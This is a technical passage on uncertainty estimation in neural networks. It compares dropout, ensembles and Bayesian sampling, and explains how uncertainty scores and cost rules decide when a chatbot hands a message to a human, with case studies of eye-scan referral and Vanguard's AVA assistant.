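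In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested models on data that differed from their training data. They blurred, darkened and otherwise corrupted test images in 16 ways, at five intensities, and scrambled some of the features in a dataset of clicks on online adverts. The table gives median scores over the altered versions. The Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, and the calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy. Lower is better for both.

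| Data and score | Plain network | Dropout | Dropout in last layer only | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Brier | 0.425 | 0.349 | 0.416 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, Brier | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.723 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet, calibration | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Advert clicks, Brier | 0.385 | 0.373 | 0.379 | 0.366 |
| Advert clicks, calibration | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

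The ensemble had the best Brier score on all three. On CIFAR-10, dropout achieved about 60% of the ensemble's improvement over a plain network, with a single training run. On ImageNet, dropout improved calibration but made the Brier score worse. It did well on the advert data, where it overtook the ensemble once the scrambling was severe. Doubling the width of a single image network didn't help, so the ensemble's advantage wasn't simply due to having more weights.

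Their experiment with text is closer to what a chatbot does. They trained a small recurrent network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then mixed in posts on ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. The ensemble gave the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy by a clear margin. Dropout separated familiar from unfamiliar text better than the plain network did. The comparison somewhat favoured the ensemble because it used ten networks, while dropout used five passes.

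### Sampling from the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the usual reference for judging methods that need less computation, because its samples come from the true posterior if it runs long enough. It treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower. The computer gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point as a new sample. Every step requires a calculation over the whole training set.

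Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a 20-layer image network, using 512 of Google's specialised TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps. They made three runs, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 720 in total. This took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Ovadia and colleagues trained a similar network in 200 passes, so the same computation would have been enough for about 300,000 such training runs.

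| Method | Accuracy, ordinary CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Same answer as HMC, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between runs) |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference, separate variances | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

On ordinary images, HMC was the most accurate method. The ensemble came closer to it than variational inference, an explicitly Bayesian method, even though the ensemble is not explicitly Bayesian. On corrupted images, HMC was slightly less accurate than a single network, so a closer approximation to the posterior does not guarantee better answers when inputs change.

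Izmailov and colleagues also tested how well each method recognised unfamiliar images, by calculating the chance that it would assign higher uncertainty to a random unfamiliar image than to a random familiar one. For pictures of house numbers, this was 0.88 with HMC and 0.85 with an ensemble, but 0.99 with a method designed for the task. This supports the view of Aldomà and colleagues that a system needs a separate check for inputs outside its domain, since even very computationally intensive Bayesian inference did not replace one.

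These comparisons did not include dropout. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) compared dropout and ensembles with HMC on small artificial problems, using 1,000 HMC samples as the reference. Ensembles were consistently closer to HMC than dropout was, and they gave reasonable approximations even with few members. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) points out that neither dropout nor ensembles reach the true posterior, even with infinitely many passes or networks.

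### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons are less one-sided. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. An ensemble of ten networks predicted more accurately than dropout with learned rates, but its uncertainty ranges were far too narrow, while dropout's ranges covered the true results. Training the dropout network took about 2.6 hours on a free graphics processor, while the ensemble needed ten full training runs on a much faster one. Each prediction then took 50 passes with dropout and ten with the ensemble. The test involved one component and two design variables, and the paper suggests that more varied shapes might make the ensemble members differ more.

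In *Hesitation is defeat?*, Manzo and Ive (2025) found that dropout did better than an ensemble on text. They trained BERT to decide from radiologists' reports whether a patient had oedema, a build-up of fluid, and checked whether the model was more uncertain about reports on which the labels disagreed. With ten predictions per report, the correlation between the spread of predictions and disagreement was 0.35 for dropout and 0.16 for the ensemble.

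Manzo and Ive describe the disagreement as a stand-in for human uncertainty, but two rule-based programs, not doctors, labelled the reports. Each program labelled each report as positive, negative or uncertain, and Manzo and Ive replaced each "uncertain" at random with positive or negative. This raised the rate of disagreement from 3.6% to 10.8%, so at least two-thirds of the disagreements came from the random replacement. When they instead counted every uncertain label as positive, the correlations were 0.15 for dropout and 0.16 for the ensemble. When they counted them all as negative, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.07.

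Predictive entropy also gave almost identical results for the two methods, 0.546 and 0.544, even with the random labels. An operator who uses entropy to decide on escalation would have gained nothing in ranking by choosing either method over the other, but dropout would have needed nine fewer training runs.

### Does it run in constant time?

Gal and Ghahramani wrote that the passes can run concurrently, "resulting in constant running time identical to that of standard dropout". With enough idle hardware, the customer doesn't wait any longer than with standard dropout, but the total computation still grows in proportion to the number of passes. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, object that running the passes concurrently may be impossible where resources are limited. Their extended study, *Uncertainty Quantification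 for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), rates dropout's training effort as minimal but its prediction effort as high, the same as for an ensemble.

*AVA* (Yu, Chen and Zaidi, 2020) describes a chatbot that helps telephone staff at the investment company Vanguard. The chatbot's intent classifier, a 12-layer BERT network, used a single ordinary pass for each answer. With ten simulated users sending questions at once, it answered 8.9 questions a second on one Amazon server without a graphics processor, and each user waited 1.1 seconds on average.

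The team's dropout experiments used 100 passes. If the passes share no computation, the same server can answer 8.9/100 = 0.089 questions a second, or about one every 11 seconds. With ten users at once, each would wait nearly two minutes. Vanguard could restore the original speed by spreading the passes over 100 servers, but it would then pay for 100 servers instead of one.

The delay may matter more than the expense. At 11 seconds per message, one server can still handle about 320 questions an hour, probably far more than an employee could. But a customer waiting in a chat window would notice the delay on every message, including the easy ones.

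### Making the passes cheaper

The simplest way to save time is to process the T copies of a message as one batch. Fetching weights from memory takes time, and batching lets the processor use each weight it fetches for all the copies. An ensemble can't save time this way because each member has its own weights. Batching doesn't reduce the arithmetic, though, so it helps most on a graphics processor with spare capacity. On a busy server, the copies use capacity needed for other customers' messages.

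Restricting dropout to the late layers does reduce the arithmetic. The computer can then calculate the earlier layers' output once and reuse it. If a full pass costs m and the part with dropout costs d, then T passes cost

m + d(T − 1)

instead of mT. With dropout only in the last of 12 equally expensive layers, 100 passes cost as much as 9.25 full ones, and the Vanguard server could handle about one question a second. With dropout only before the final classification step, the extra cost almost disappears. That step has about 768 × 381 weights, for 768 features and 381 kinds of request, so 99 more passes through it take about 29 million multiplications. One pass through the layers below takes roughly 85 million for every word in the question.

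Last-layer dropout takes less computation but may lose most of the benefit. On the newsgroup posts, Ovadia and colleagues found that it gave more wrong answers with high confidence than a plain network did, especially on completely unrelated text. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of passes made little difference to last-layer dropout.

Making fewer passes is a safer economy, and an operator can change the number at any time without retraining. If the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, the relative error in the estimated standard deviation is about

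1/√(2(T − 1))

The relative standard error of the estimated standard deviation is 35% for five passes, 24% for ten, 16% for 20 and 7% for 100. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a comparison of methods for engineering simulations, gives the same 16% for its 20 dropout passes and 35% for its ensemble of five. Using ten passes would cut the Vanguard server's time to about 1.1 seconds per question when it handles one at a time. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of the improvement in dropout's Brier score on blurred images came from the first five passes. But *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that dropout often needs more passes than methods that take more computation to train.

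At five passes, dropout takes about as much computation to run as an ensemble of five networks. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports the same for its own method, which randomly switches the network's non-linear functions and also makes five passes through one trained network. Both methods need less training and storage than the ensemble because they use one network instead of five. For a company that retrains its chatbot often, this could be reason enough to choose dropout over an ensemble.

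An operator could also run one ordinary pass first and add dropout passes only when the top probability is below, say, 0.95. If a fifth of messages need 100 more passes, the average is 21 passes per message. But this would skip the extra passes for confident mistakes, which are the errors they are meant to catch.

Other methods avoid repeated passes. *Sampling-Free Variational Inference of Bayesian Neural Networks by Variance Backpropagation* (2018) calculates how variance moves through the network instead of estimating it from samples. This is simple for a single layer with dropout, where the variances of the units' contributions can be summed, but later non-linear layers generally require approximations.

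Distillation moves most of the repeated computation to training. An engineer runs the dropout network many times on each message in a large set, records the average and spread of its outputs, and trains a second network to predict both in one pass. Running 100 passes on each of the 22,630 labelled questions that Vanguard collected would take the same server about three days, and would only need to be done once. The second network may predict the spread poorly for messages unlike those it was trained on, so the training set should include unusual ones. These need no labels, because the first network supplies the targets, and a company could take them from its old chat logs.

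## How an uncertainty score becomes a decision to escalate

Whether a message's uncertainty score comes from dropout or from a single pass, the chatbot's operator has to decide how high it must be before an employee takes over. This threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with how much employee time a handover would take.

### The cost rule

Suppose that escalating a message costs C_human, which is mostly the employee's time, and that a wrong answer costs C_wrong in complaints, refunds and lost customers. Assume for now that a right answer costs nothing and that the employee never makes mistakes. If the chatbot is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p) C_wrong on average, while escalating always costs C_human. The chatbot should therefore answer only if

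p > 1 − C_human/C_wrong

The threshold is 0.5 when a wrong answer costs twice as much as an escalation, 0.9 when it costs ten times as much, and 0.99 when it costs a hundred times as much. If a wrong answer costs less than an escalation, the chatbot should answer every question.

Computer scientists call this "Chow's rule", and they call the choice not to answer the "reject option". In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, some of them badly printed. Chow considered both how to minimize expected loss and how to minimize errors at a given rejection rate.

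The general form of the rule allows for some mistakes being worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes a system that finds the answer with the lowest expected cost and rejects the input if that cost exceeds the cost of rejection. Suppose a message has a 0.95 probability of being a balance enquiry and a 0.05 probability of reporting a stolen card. If replying to a theft report with a balance costs as much as 50 escalations, that reply has an expected cost of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 escalations. Unless another answer has an expected cost below one escalation, the bank should hand the message over, even though 0.95 is above the simple threshold of 0.9.

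### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that the chatbot is right about 90% of the time on messages where p is 0.9. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an escalation, and the chatbot is right only 80% of the time when its softmax gives 0.95. It will answer these messages, even though doing so is on average twice as bad (0.2 × 10 = 2) as handing them over.

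The probability doesn't have to be exact, however, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96. If estimates often fall on the wrong side, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows. That paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which would suit a chatbot that is overconfident about card cancellations but not about balances.

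A raw dropout variance only ranks messages from less to more uncertain. It isn't a probability, so the operator can't compare it with a probability threshold of 0.9. To get probabilities from the ranking, the operator needs messages with known correct labels. If 500 of them have a variance between 0.02 and 0.03, and the chatbot gets 430 of these right, then its probability of being right on a new message in that range is about 0.86.

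### Coverage and errors

Ranking questions by uncertainty is enough for a system to make fewer mistakes by answering fewer questions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes this trade-off in terms of coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers itself, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers.

The numbers in the following table are invented. A chatbot receives 1,000 messages and would get 850 right if it answered them all. Its operator escalates the most uncertain messages first. The last two columns give the total cost of errors and escalations, as a multiple of the cost of one escalation.

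| Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered | Total cost if an error costs 2 | Total cost if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 15% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 90% | 90 | 10% | 280 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 48 | 6% | 296 | 680 |
| 60% | 12 | 2% | 424 | 520 |
| 40% | 4 | 1% | 608 | 640 |

Of these options, 90% coverage is cheapest when an error costs as much as two escalations, and 60% is cheapest when it costs as much as ten. The rule applies to each message, not to the average. For an operator whose threshold for p is 0.9, moving from 80% to 60% coverage saves money, even though only 6% of the answers at 80% coverage are wrong. The move escalates 200 more messages, of which the chatbot would have answered 36 (18%) incorrectly.

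Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with one that ranks every right answer ahead of every wrong one. With this perfect ranking, the invented chatbot could answer 850 messages without an error, and at 90% coverage it would make 50 errors instead of 90. No real system can reach this limit if some messages are ambiguous. They attribute the rest of the shortfall to weak classifiers, poor rankings, small test sets, and practical problems such as a change in the inputs.

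Better calibration does little to help a score separate right answers from wrong ones, because rescaling the score rarely changes the order of the messages. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates this with two simulated classifiers that give identical answers. One is calibrated, and the other compresses the same confidence values into the range from 0.9 to 1. Their calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, but their scores separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. An operator could use either classifier after learning a threshold from labelled cases, but would never escalate a message if they applied the cost rule directly to the second classifier with a threshold of 0.9.

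Franc and colleagues prove that a correct ranking of inputs is sufficient for three goals: the lowest total loss, the highest coverage at a given error rate, and the lowest error rate at a given coverage. For each goal, the best strategy is to rank inputs by their expected loss from error and cut the ranking at one point, and only the position of that cut depends on the goal.

### Setting the threshold

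Geifman and El-Yaniv set the cut-off using labelled examples. Their program sorts the examples by score and searches for the cut-off that lets the model answer as many as possible while keeping the error rate on those answers below a target, with an allowance for chance. They tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs with a network that got 6.5% of them wrong, using the softmax probability as the score. They chose the cut-off on about 5,000 photographs and allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the target. With a target of 1%, the system answered 79% of a separate set of photographs and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

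Allowing for chance makes strict error targets hard to meet with little data. If the chatbot answers n of the labelled messages and gets them all right, the operator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below b only when (1 − b)ⁿ is at most 0.05. For an error rate of 1%, n must be at least 299. The guarantee also assumes that new messages resemble the labelled ones.

Weiss and Tonella doubt that the errors in a labelled set represent the errors a system will make in use, so they set the threshold only by false alarms, the share of right answers that the system may needlessly hand over. On handwritten digits, with a limit of 10%, a system using a plain softmax score handed over 12% of ordinary images, and nearly all the answers it kept were right. On corrupted images, the same threshold raised accuracy from 76% to 96% among the answers it kept, but the system handed over 51% of the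 images. If a bank's messages changed this much, it would need about four times as many employees to handle escalations.

Many operators can't add staff that quickly, so they may prefer to start from the number of conversations their employees can take. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this version of the problem, in which nobody can put a precise cost on an escalation but people can process only a limited number. If a bank gets 2,000 messages a day and its staff can take 300, it sets the threshold at the score that 15% of recent messages exceeded. The bank needs no labels or cost estimates, but it can't control the error rate. In the invented example, escalating 15% of messages would leave an error rate between 6% and 10%.

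### Four reasons to escalate

A chatbot may need to hand over a message because it is unsure of the answer, the question is out of scope, the matter needs a person, or the customer asks for one. An uncertainty score reliably helps only with the first of these. For example, the earlier message "I need to change my card" has a high predictive entropy because it has two possible meanings.

The score catches only some out-of-scope questions. "Can you recommend a solicitor?" matches nothing on a bank's list of requests, so the dropout passes may well disagree about it. "How do I pay my parking fine?" isn't a banking question either, but it shares most of its words with requests to pay a bill, and the classifier may label it as one with a probability of 0.98 on every pass.

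Other messages need a person even though the classifier identifies the request correctly. "Someone is using my stolen card right now" is clearly a report of fraud, so the uncertainty is low, but the bank may want an employee to deal with it immediately. The cost rule doesn't account for this because it assumes that a correct answer has no cost. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes this assumption as the usual choice. If even a correct automatic reply would cost the bank more than an escalation, the chatbot should escalate however high p is. The simplest solution is a list of requests that always go to an employee.

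A customer may also write, "Let me talk to a human." A classifier trained to recognise this request will probably do so with near certainty, so a rule based only on uncertainty would keep the conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot should escalate because the customer asked for a human.

The score also misses answers that are confidently wrong. If a customer writes, "I've found my card, so please don't cancel it," a classifier that relies on the words "cancel" and "card" may give cancellation a probability of 0.99 on every pass. A threshold low enough to stop this answer would also escalate most of the correct ones. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, warn of the same danger in screening for eye disease, where a doctor never sees a missed case if the model was certain that the eye was healthy. A bank can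 find some of these errors by having employees check a random sample of the conversations the chatbot answered. It can also ask customers to confirm before it does anything irreversible.

### Referring eye scans to doctors

The best direct evidence that dropout helps to choose cases for human review comes from diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues trained networks on 80% of 35,126 retina photographs that clinicians had graded for severity. They then ranked 53,576 test photographs by the standard deviation of the predictions across dropout passes, set aside the most uncertain for a doctor, and measured accuracy on the rest.

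Leibig and colleagues tested referral on the task of detecting at least mild disease. Referring the most uncertain 20% of the photographs raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90%. Referring 20% at random gave about 87%. They also measured the AUC, the chance that a random diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a random healthy one. Referring 30% raised the AUC from 0.889 to 0.918, and from 0.936 to 0.968 on 1,200 photographs from a separate collection.

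The uncertain photographs were also ones that a doctor might want to see. At one threshold, nearly 20% of the referred photographs came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of those not referred. The score was less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Leibig and colleagues showed the networks everyday photographs from ImageNet, the uncertainty scores overlapped too much with those for the main set of retina photographs to tell the two apart. A second network, trained to reproduce the first network's internal features for retina photographs, separated them much better.

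The plain softmax score did worse than dropout in this study. When the task was to detect mild disease, referring up to about 30% of photographs by the softmax score was worse than referring them at random. This may be partly because the baseline was unusually weak. The networks had dropout after every convolutional layer, and Gal found that rescaling the weights for a single pass can work badly in such networks.

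Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, made a cleaner comparison by running the same trained weights with 100 dropout passes and with a single ordinary pass. They repeated it with nine separately trained networks. The table shows accuracy on the photographs the model kept.

| Share referred | Dropout, 100 passes | Same network, single pass | Deep ensemble | Random referral |
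|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.2% | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| 30% | 87.1% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| 50% | 91.3% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 84.8% |

Since the methods were about equally accurate with no referral, the gap at 50% referral comes from better ranking of photographs by uncertainty. This is strong evidence for dropout on this task, but the networks were weak. About 81% of the test photographs showed no sight-threatening disease, so a program that always predicted no such disease would have been right that often.

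Band and colleagues repeated the exercise with a larger network and only five dropout passes. The dropout network's accuracy rose from 90.9% with no referral to 97.4% with half the photographs referred. The accuracy of a separately trained ordinary network rose from 88.6% to 95.9%. Referral therefore cut the error rate by 71% with dropout and by 64% with the ordinary network, a much smaller advantage for dropout than in the earlier study. Dropout did better in a test on severe disease, which the networks had not seen in training. It reached 100% accuracy when doctors took about half the cases, while the ordinary network reached it only when they took almost 20 percentage points more.

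Referral worked much worse on photographs from India, where clinics used different cameras and saw different patients. Dropout's AUC was 94.0% with no referral, higher than on the familiar photographs, but fell to 87.4% with half referred and 65.3% with 70% referred. The ordinary network's AUC fell further, to 55.4%. Referring photographs by uncertainty had become worse than referring them at random, and checking only the performance with no referral would not have revealed this. Yet Filos and colleagues had found that referring half of the photographs from the same collection raised dropout's AUC from 74.0% to 79.9% with their smaller network. A successful test of one network is evidently weak evidence about another, even on the same data.

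### The plain softmax score as a rival

Outside these studies, dropout has often had no advantage. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the top softmax probability from one pass with the variance of that probability across dropout passes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two gave nearly identical error rates at every level of coverage. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout.

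The ImageNet experiment applied dropout only in the last fully connected layer and used only the variance, which may explain part of its result. Variance misses inputs for which every pass gives the same near-even probabilities, such as the message about changing a card, while the softmax score and predictive entropy flag them. In the eye study, however, Leibig and colleagues found that entropy worked about as well as the standard deviation.

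Broader comparisons also favour the simple score, or at least don't favour dropout. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores, including dropout, on six kinds of medical image, among them the main set of retina photographs. None consistently beat the softmax score at finding wrong answers. They measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones because, they argue, accuracy at each level of coverage can make a method look better just because its classifier is more accurate. Weiss and Tonella ranked 15 combinations of method and score on three image tasks, with lower ranks being better. The three softmax scores had average ranks between 6.2 and 6.7, and the four dropout scores between 6.1 and 7.3.

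*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) likewise found that no common method beat the softmax score across a range of realistic failures. It also warns that rounding puts the softmax score at a disadvantage in some comparisons. When the computer stores too few digits, different probabilities very close to 1 can become identical, so they can no longer be ranked. Calculating the softmax with 64-bit numbers avoids this and adds almost no computation.

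All these tests used images, so a bank would still have to compare the two scores on its own messages.

### Learning to defer

The operator can also train a score for this purpose and apply the threshold to that. Franc and colleagues propose training a second model on labelled examples to predict the classifier's error. For a chatbot, this second model could take both the softmax probability and the dropout variance as inputs, so the operator wouldn't have to choose between them.

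*SelectiveNet* (2019) trains the classifier and the reject option together for a chosen level of coverage. In one image test at 75% coverage, its error rate was 26.8% lower than that of a dropout threshold. Dropout and softmax thresholds again performed about equally. Training for a particular coverage fits the network to the inputs it will answer, but does not account for what happens to the rest.

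Learning to defer includes the human in the calculation. Suppose the employee is right with probability h. Escalating then costs C_human + (1 − h) C_wrong, and the chatbot should escalate only if

h − p > C_human/C_wrong

If h is 1, this is Chow's rule again. Suppose that a wrong answer is as bad as ten escalations, so the chatbot should escalate only when the employee's probability of being right is more than 0.1 higher than its own. For a message about an unusual fee, the chatbot might be right with probability 0.7 and the employee with probability 0.98, so the chatbot should escalate. For a garbled message of four words, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.75, and the difference of 0.05 is too small to justify escalating. An uncertainty score doesn't distinguish between the two messages because it measures only p.

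To train such a system, an engineer needs the correct label for each message and a record of what an employee decided. The network gets an extra output for "hand over". The training loss adds C_wrong for each wrong answer the network gives and C_human for each handover, plus another C_wrong if the employee's recorded decision was wrong. The network thus learns to hand over only the kinds of messages that staff handle much better than it does.

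The eye studies report accuracy only on the photographs that the model kept, but the combined accuracy also depends on h. Leibig and colleagues found that the most uncertain photographs came mainly from the grades on either side of the line between healthy and diseased, where doctors probably make more mistakes too. If doctors were right on 90% of the half that Band and colleagues' dropout network referred, the combined accuracy would be 93.7%, compared with 97.4% on the half it kept.

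Learning to defer requires records of employees handling many messages that the chatbot could have answered, and few companies have them. The records also go out of date as staff leave or gain experience. An employee who sees the chatbot's suggested answer at handover may also be less accurate than one who reads only the customer's message. Bernhardt and colleagues cite evidence that a model's wrong predictions can mislead even experts.

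## The Vanguard assistant that tested dropout as an escalation signal

Yu and colleagues, who built Vanguard's AVA chatbot, compared three ways of deciding which questions to escalate, and the company deployed one that doesn't use dropout. They circulated the study in 2020 and published it in a journal in August 2021.

### The assistant and its questions

AVA, short for "A Vanguard Assistant", answers questions from phone agents while they have a client on the line. Previously, an agent who didn't know something put the client on hold and asked a group of in-house experts. With AVA, the agent types the question into Microsoft Teams, a classifier assigns it to one of 381 intents (kinds of request), and other software finds the answer in a collection of documents. If the classifier is too uncertain, the question goes to the experts. Yu and colleagues wanted to shorten hold times, reduce the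 need for experts, and eventually let clients use the system themselves.

A wrong answer from AVA probably does less harm than one from a chatbot that talks to customers directly, because an agent may notice that the answer is about the wrong subject before repeating it to the customer.

A business team spent about a year preparing the data from records of conversations between agents and experts. They selected 22,630 in-scope questions, or about 59 per intent. The intents are so narrow that two questions with different intents may differ only in the reply they need. A 12-layer BERT network chose the right intent for 94.4% of in-scope questions, compared with 82.0% for logistic regression, a much simpler method based on word frequencies.

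The team also wrote 17,395 questions that AVA should escalate. Some are unrelated to the job, such as "What is a hippopotamus?" Others are about Vanguard's business but need a person to find out more, such as "How can we get into an account with only one security question?" An uncertainty score may well miss the second kind. Because the team made these questions up, their number doesn't measure how often agents ask such things.

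Spelling mistakes separately caused errors. Swapping two letters in one word of each question reduced the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 83.5%, and doing so in three words reduced it to 52%. The team added a program that corrects spelling before classification, which raised these figures to 93% and 85%. They argue that, with this program and careful labelling, the remaining uncertainty was mainly epistemic. That seems optimistic, since an ambiguous question can still be ambiguous when it is spelled correctly.

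### Three ways to decide

The simplest of the three methods makes one ordinary pass through the network and calculates the entropy of the softmax probabilities. AVA escalates the question if the entropy is at or above a cut-off b. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two intents give an entropy of 0.33, and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.61. With a cut-off of 0.55, AVA would answer in the first case and escalate in the second.

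The dropout method makes 100 random passes and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each intent's probability. AVA answers only if some intent has a mean above a floor c and a standard deviation below a ceiling d. A low standard deviation isn't enough, because an intent's probability can be low in every pass. With one pair of limits that the team learned, c = 0.79 and d = 0.026, AVA would answer a question if its most likely intent had a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02, but would escalate it if the standard deviation were 0.08.

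For the last method, the team retrained BERT with a 382nd "dummy" class made of escalation questions. AVA escalates whatever the network puts in that class.

For the entropy and dropout methods, Yu and colleagues trained BERT on 80% of the in-scope questions. They set the thresholds using most of the remaining 20% and some escalation questions. They then tested each method on 906 in-scope questions and 4,000 escalation questions they had set aside.

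They also tested how the dropout rate affected the scores, using the same rate throughout the network because trying every combination would have taken too long. After 30 rounds of training, networks with different rates had similar accuracy and uncertainty. The team used 10% for the main comparison. The average standard deviation was higher for escalation questions than for in-scope ones. This difference was a good reason to continue, but a threshold applies to individual questions, and the two groups' scores can still overlap a great deal.

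### No weight decay

Gal and Ghahramani's variance formula adds a noise term, 1/τ, to the spread between passes. The formula is for numerical outputs, so the term does not apply to AVA's probabilities. Yu and colleagues write that they used no regularization, and conclude from this that the term is effectively zero and only the spread remains.

The missing weight decay is a bigger problem, because without it the Bayesian derivation would need an infinitely wide prior. Training AVA's classifier was therefore not the approximate inference that the derivation describes, so the case for using the spread between passes depends on the test results.

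### What the loss function charges for an escalation

The team chose the thresholds that minimised the total loss over a set of questions set aside for this purpose. Each question has a list of 382 target values. The first 381 are for the intents, with a 1 for the right intent and 0 for the others. For an escalation question, all 381 are 0. The last target is for escalating and is a constant δ for every question. AVA's decision is also a list of 382 values, with a 1 for the option it chose and 0 elsewhere. The loss for each question is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

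The team used δ = 0.5. A right answer to an in-scope question then has a loss of 0.5² = 0.25, because the decision matches every target except the last. Escalating the question also misses the right intent, so the loss is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. A wrong answer both misses the right intent and chooses a wrong one, which raises the loss to 1 + 1 + 0.5² = 2.25.

| Question and decision | Loss | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 1 |
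|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope, answered rightly | δ² | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |
| In-scope, escalated | 1 + (1 − δ)² | 1.81 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1 |
| In-scope, answered wrongly | 2 + δ² | 2.01 | 2.25 | 2.81 | 3 |
| Escalation question, escalated | (1 − δ)² | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Escalation question, answered | 1 + δ² | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 2 |

An escalation at δ = 0.5 carries a penalty 1 point higher than a right answer, and a wrong answer carries one 2 points higher. An error is therefore twice as bad as an escalation, as Yu and colleagues say.

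Their reading of other values doesn't fit the formula. They write that δ = 1 makes a wrong answer cost the same as human effort. According to the formula, δ = 1 makes escalation free, since escalating an in-scope question has the same loss as answering it rightly. Errors and escalations cost the same at δ = 0. In general, the formula makes

C_human/C_wrong = 1 − δ

so δ is the same as the probability threshold in Chow's rule. Yu and colleagues seem to have taken the ratio to be δ itself, which is correct only at 0.5. The mistake doesn't affect their main results, but it could mislead a company that copied the method. If an error were ten times as bad as an escalation, the company would set δ to 0.1 on their reading, and the chatbot would answer in-scope questions even when it had little more than a 10% chance of being right. The correct value is 0.9.

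### Results

The table gives the results on the test questions. "Used" is the number of escalation questions that the team used to learn the thresholds or, for the dummy class, to train the network. "Accepted" is the share of in-scope questions that AVA did not escalate, and "right intent" is the share it answered correctly. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of accepted questions that were in scope, recall is the share of in-scope questions that AVA accepted, and

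F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

| Method | Used | In-scope, accepted | In-scope, right intent | Escalation questions caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1,000 | 96.7% | 91.9% | 79.3% | 0.671 |
| Entropy | 5,000 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 91.2% | 0.794 |
| Entropy | 8,000 | 88.1% | 85.6% | 93.3% | 0.808 |
| Entropy | 10,000 | 83.5% | 81.7% | 95.2% | 0.816 |
| Dropout | 100 | 93.9% | 88.4% | 86.7% | 0.738 |
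| Dropout | 1,000 | 82.7% | 80.1% | 91.8% | 0.751 |
| Dropout | 2,000 | 83.2% | 80.2% | 92.0% | 0.754 |
| Dropout | 3,000 | 84.7% | 74.7% | 92.6% | 0.727 |
| Dummy class | 1,000 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 73.6% | 0.894 |
| Dummy class | 5,000 | 98.7% | 93.7% | 94.5% | 0.967 |
| Dummy class | 8,000 | 92.6% | 87.7% | 99.4% | 0.959 |
| Dummy class | 10,000 | 86.0% | 82.0% | 99.6% | 0.923 |

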